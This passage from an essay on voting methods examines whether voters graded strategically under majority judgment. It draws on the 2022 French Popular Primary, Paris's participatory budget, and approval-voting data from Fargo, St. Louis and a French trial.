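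UnHerd (2022) reports that Christiane Taubira, a former justice minister, won with "Good plus". Anne Hidalgo, the official Socialist candidate, came fifth with "Passable plus", and the little-known Anna Agueb-Porterie came last with "Inadequate". A plus means that more voters graded the candidate above the majority-grade than below it.

These results limit how many voters can have given each candidate the lowest grade:

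- **Taubira:** fewer voters graded her below Good than graded her Very Good, so less than half can have given her an Inadequate.
- **Hidalgo:** fewer voters gave her an Inadequate than gave her Fairly Good or better, so again it was less than half.
- **Agueb-Porterie:** at least half the voters gave the lowest grade.

If Taubira's supporters had all wanted to block the established politicians, Hidalgo would have been an obvious target, but most voters did not give Hidalgo the lowest grade. The candidate who did get that grade from at least half the voters was no threat to the others, and her low grades probably reflect unfamiliarity or doubts about her chances more than strategy. Some voters may still have marked down their favourite's closest rivals, but the totals for each candidate cannot reveal this because they do not show which grades came from the same person.

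The stakes were also lower than in a public election. The organisers had put Yannick Jadot, Jean-Luc Mélenchon and Hidalgo on the ballot, but all three rejected Taubira's call to unite. The vote therefore decided whom the campaign would support but did not reduce the number of candidates. Taubira withdrew in March after failing to collect the 500 endorsements from elected officials that French law requires.

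Majority judgment has a more definite effect in Paris, where the city uses it to choose projects for its participatory budget. In 2021, 65 winning projects shared €75 million, according to *Faut-il se méfier du jugement majoritaire* (2023), an article from the French think tank Terra Nova. Because projects compete for the same money, a resident who wants one to win has a reason to give its competitors the lowest grade. This reason is weaker than in an election for a single office. A low grade helps only if it moves a project that would otherwise have won below the resident's favourite, and with dozens of winners it is hard to guess which projects are near the cutoff.

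### Ballots that use only the ends

Strategic score voters should use only the top and bottom of the scale, but the share of ballots that do this is not evidence of strategy when the ballot has no middle scores. This is the case in Fargo and St. Louis, where the share is 100% among voters who approved some candidates and not others. In the trial at Hérouville-Saint-Clair, where nothing was at stake, it was 11.7% on a four-step scale and 4.5% on a six-step one.

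The Popular Primary used a five-grade scale in a vote with something at stake, and its final grades show that many voters used the middle of the scale. Each candidate's final grade was the median of the grades voters gave. If everyone had graded only Very Good or Inadequate, each candidate would have finished with one of those two grades, but the first five all finished in between. With very few middle grades, this could have happened only if each of the five had split the electorate almost exactly in half between the top and bottom grades, which is hard to believe. The incentive to exaggerate therefore did not push voters to the extremes here, though a median gives them less reason to go there than a sum would.

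Measured this way, the skating judges of 2002 would look entirely honest, since only the order of their marks counted.
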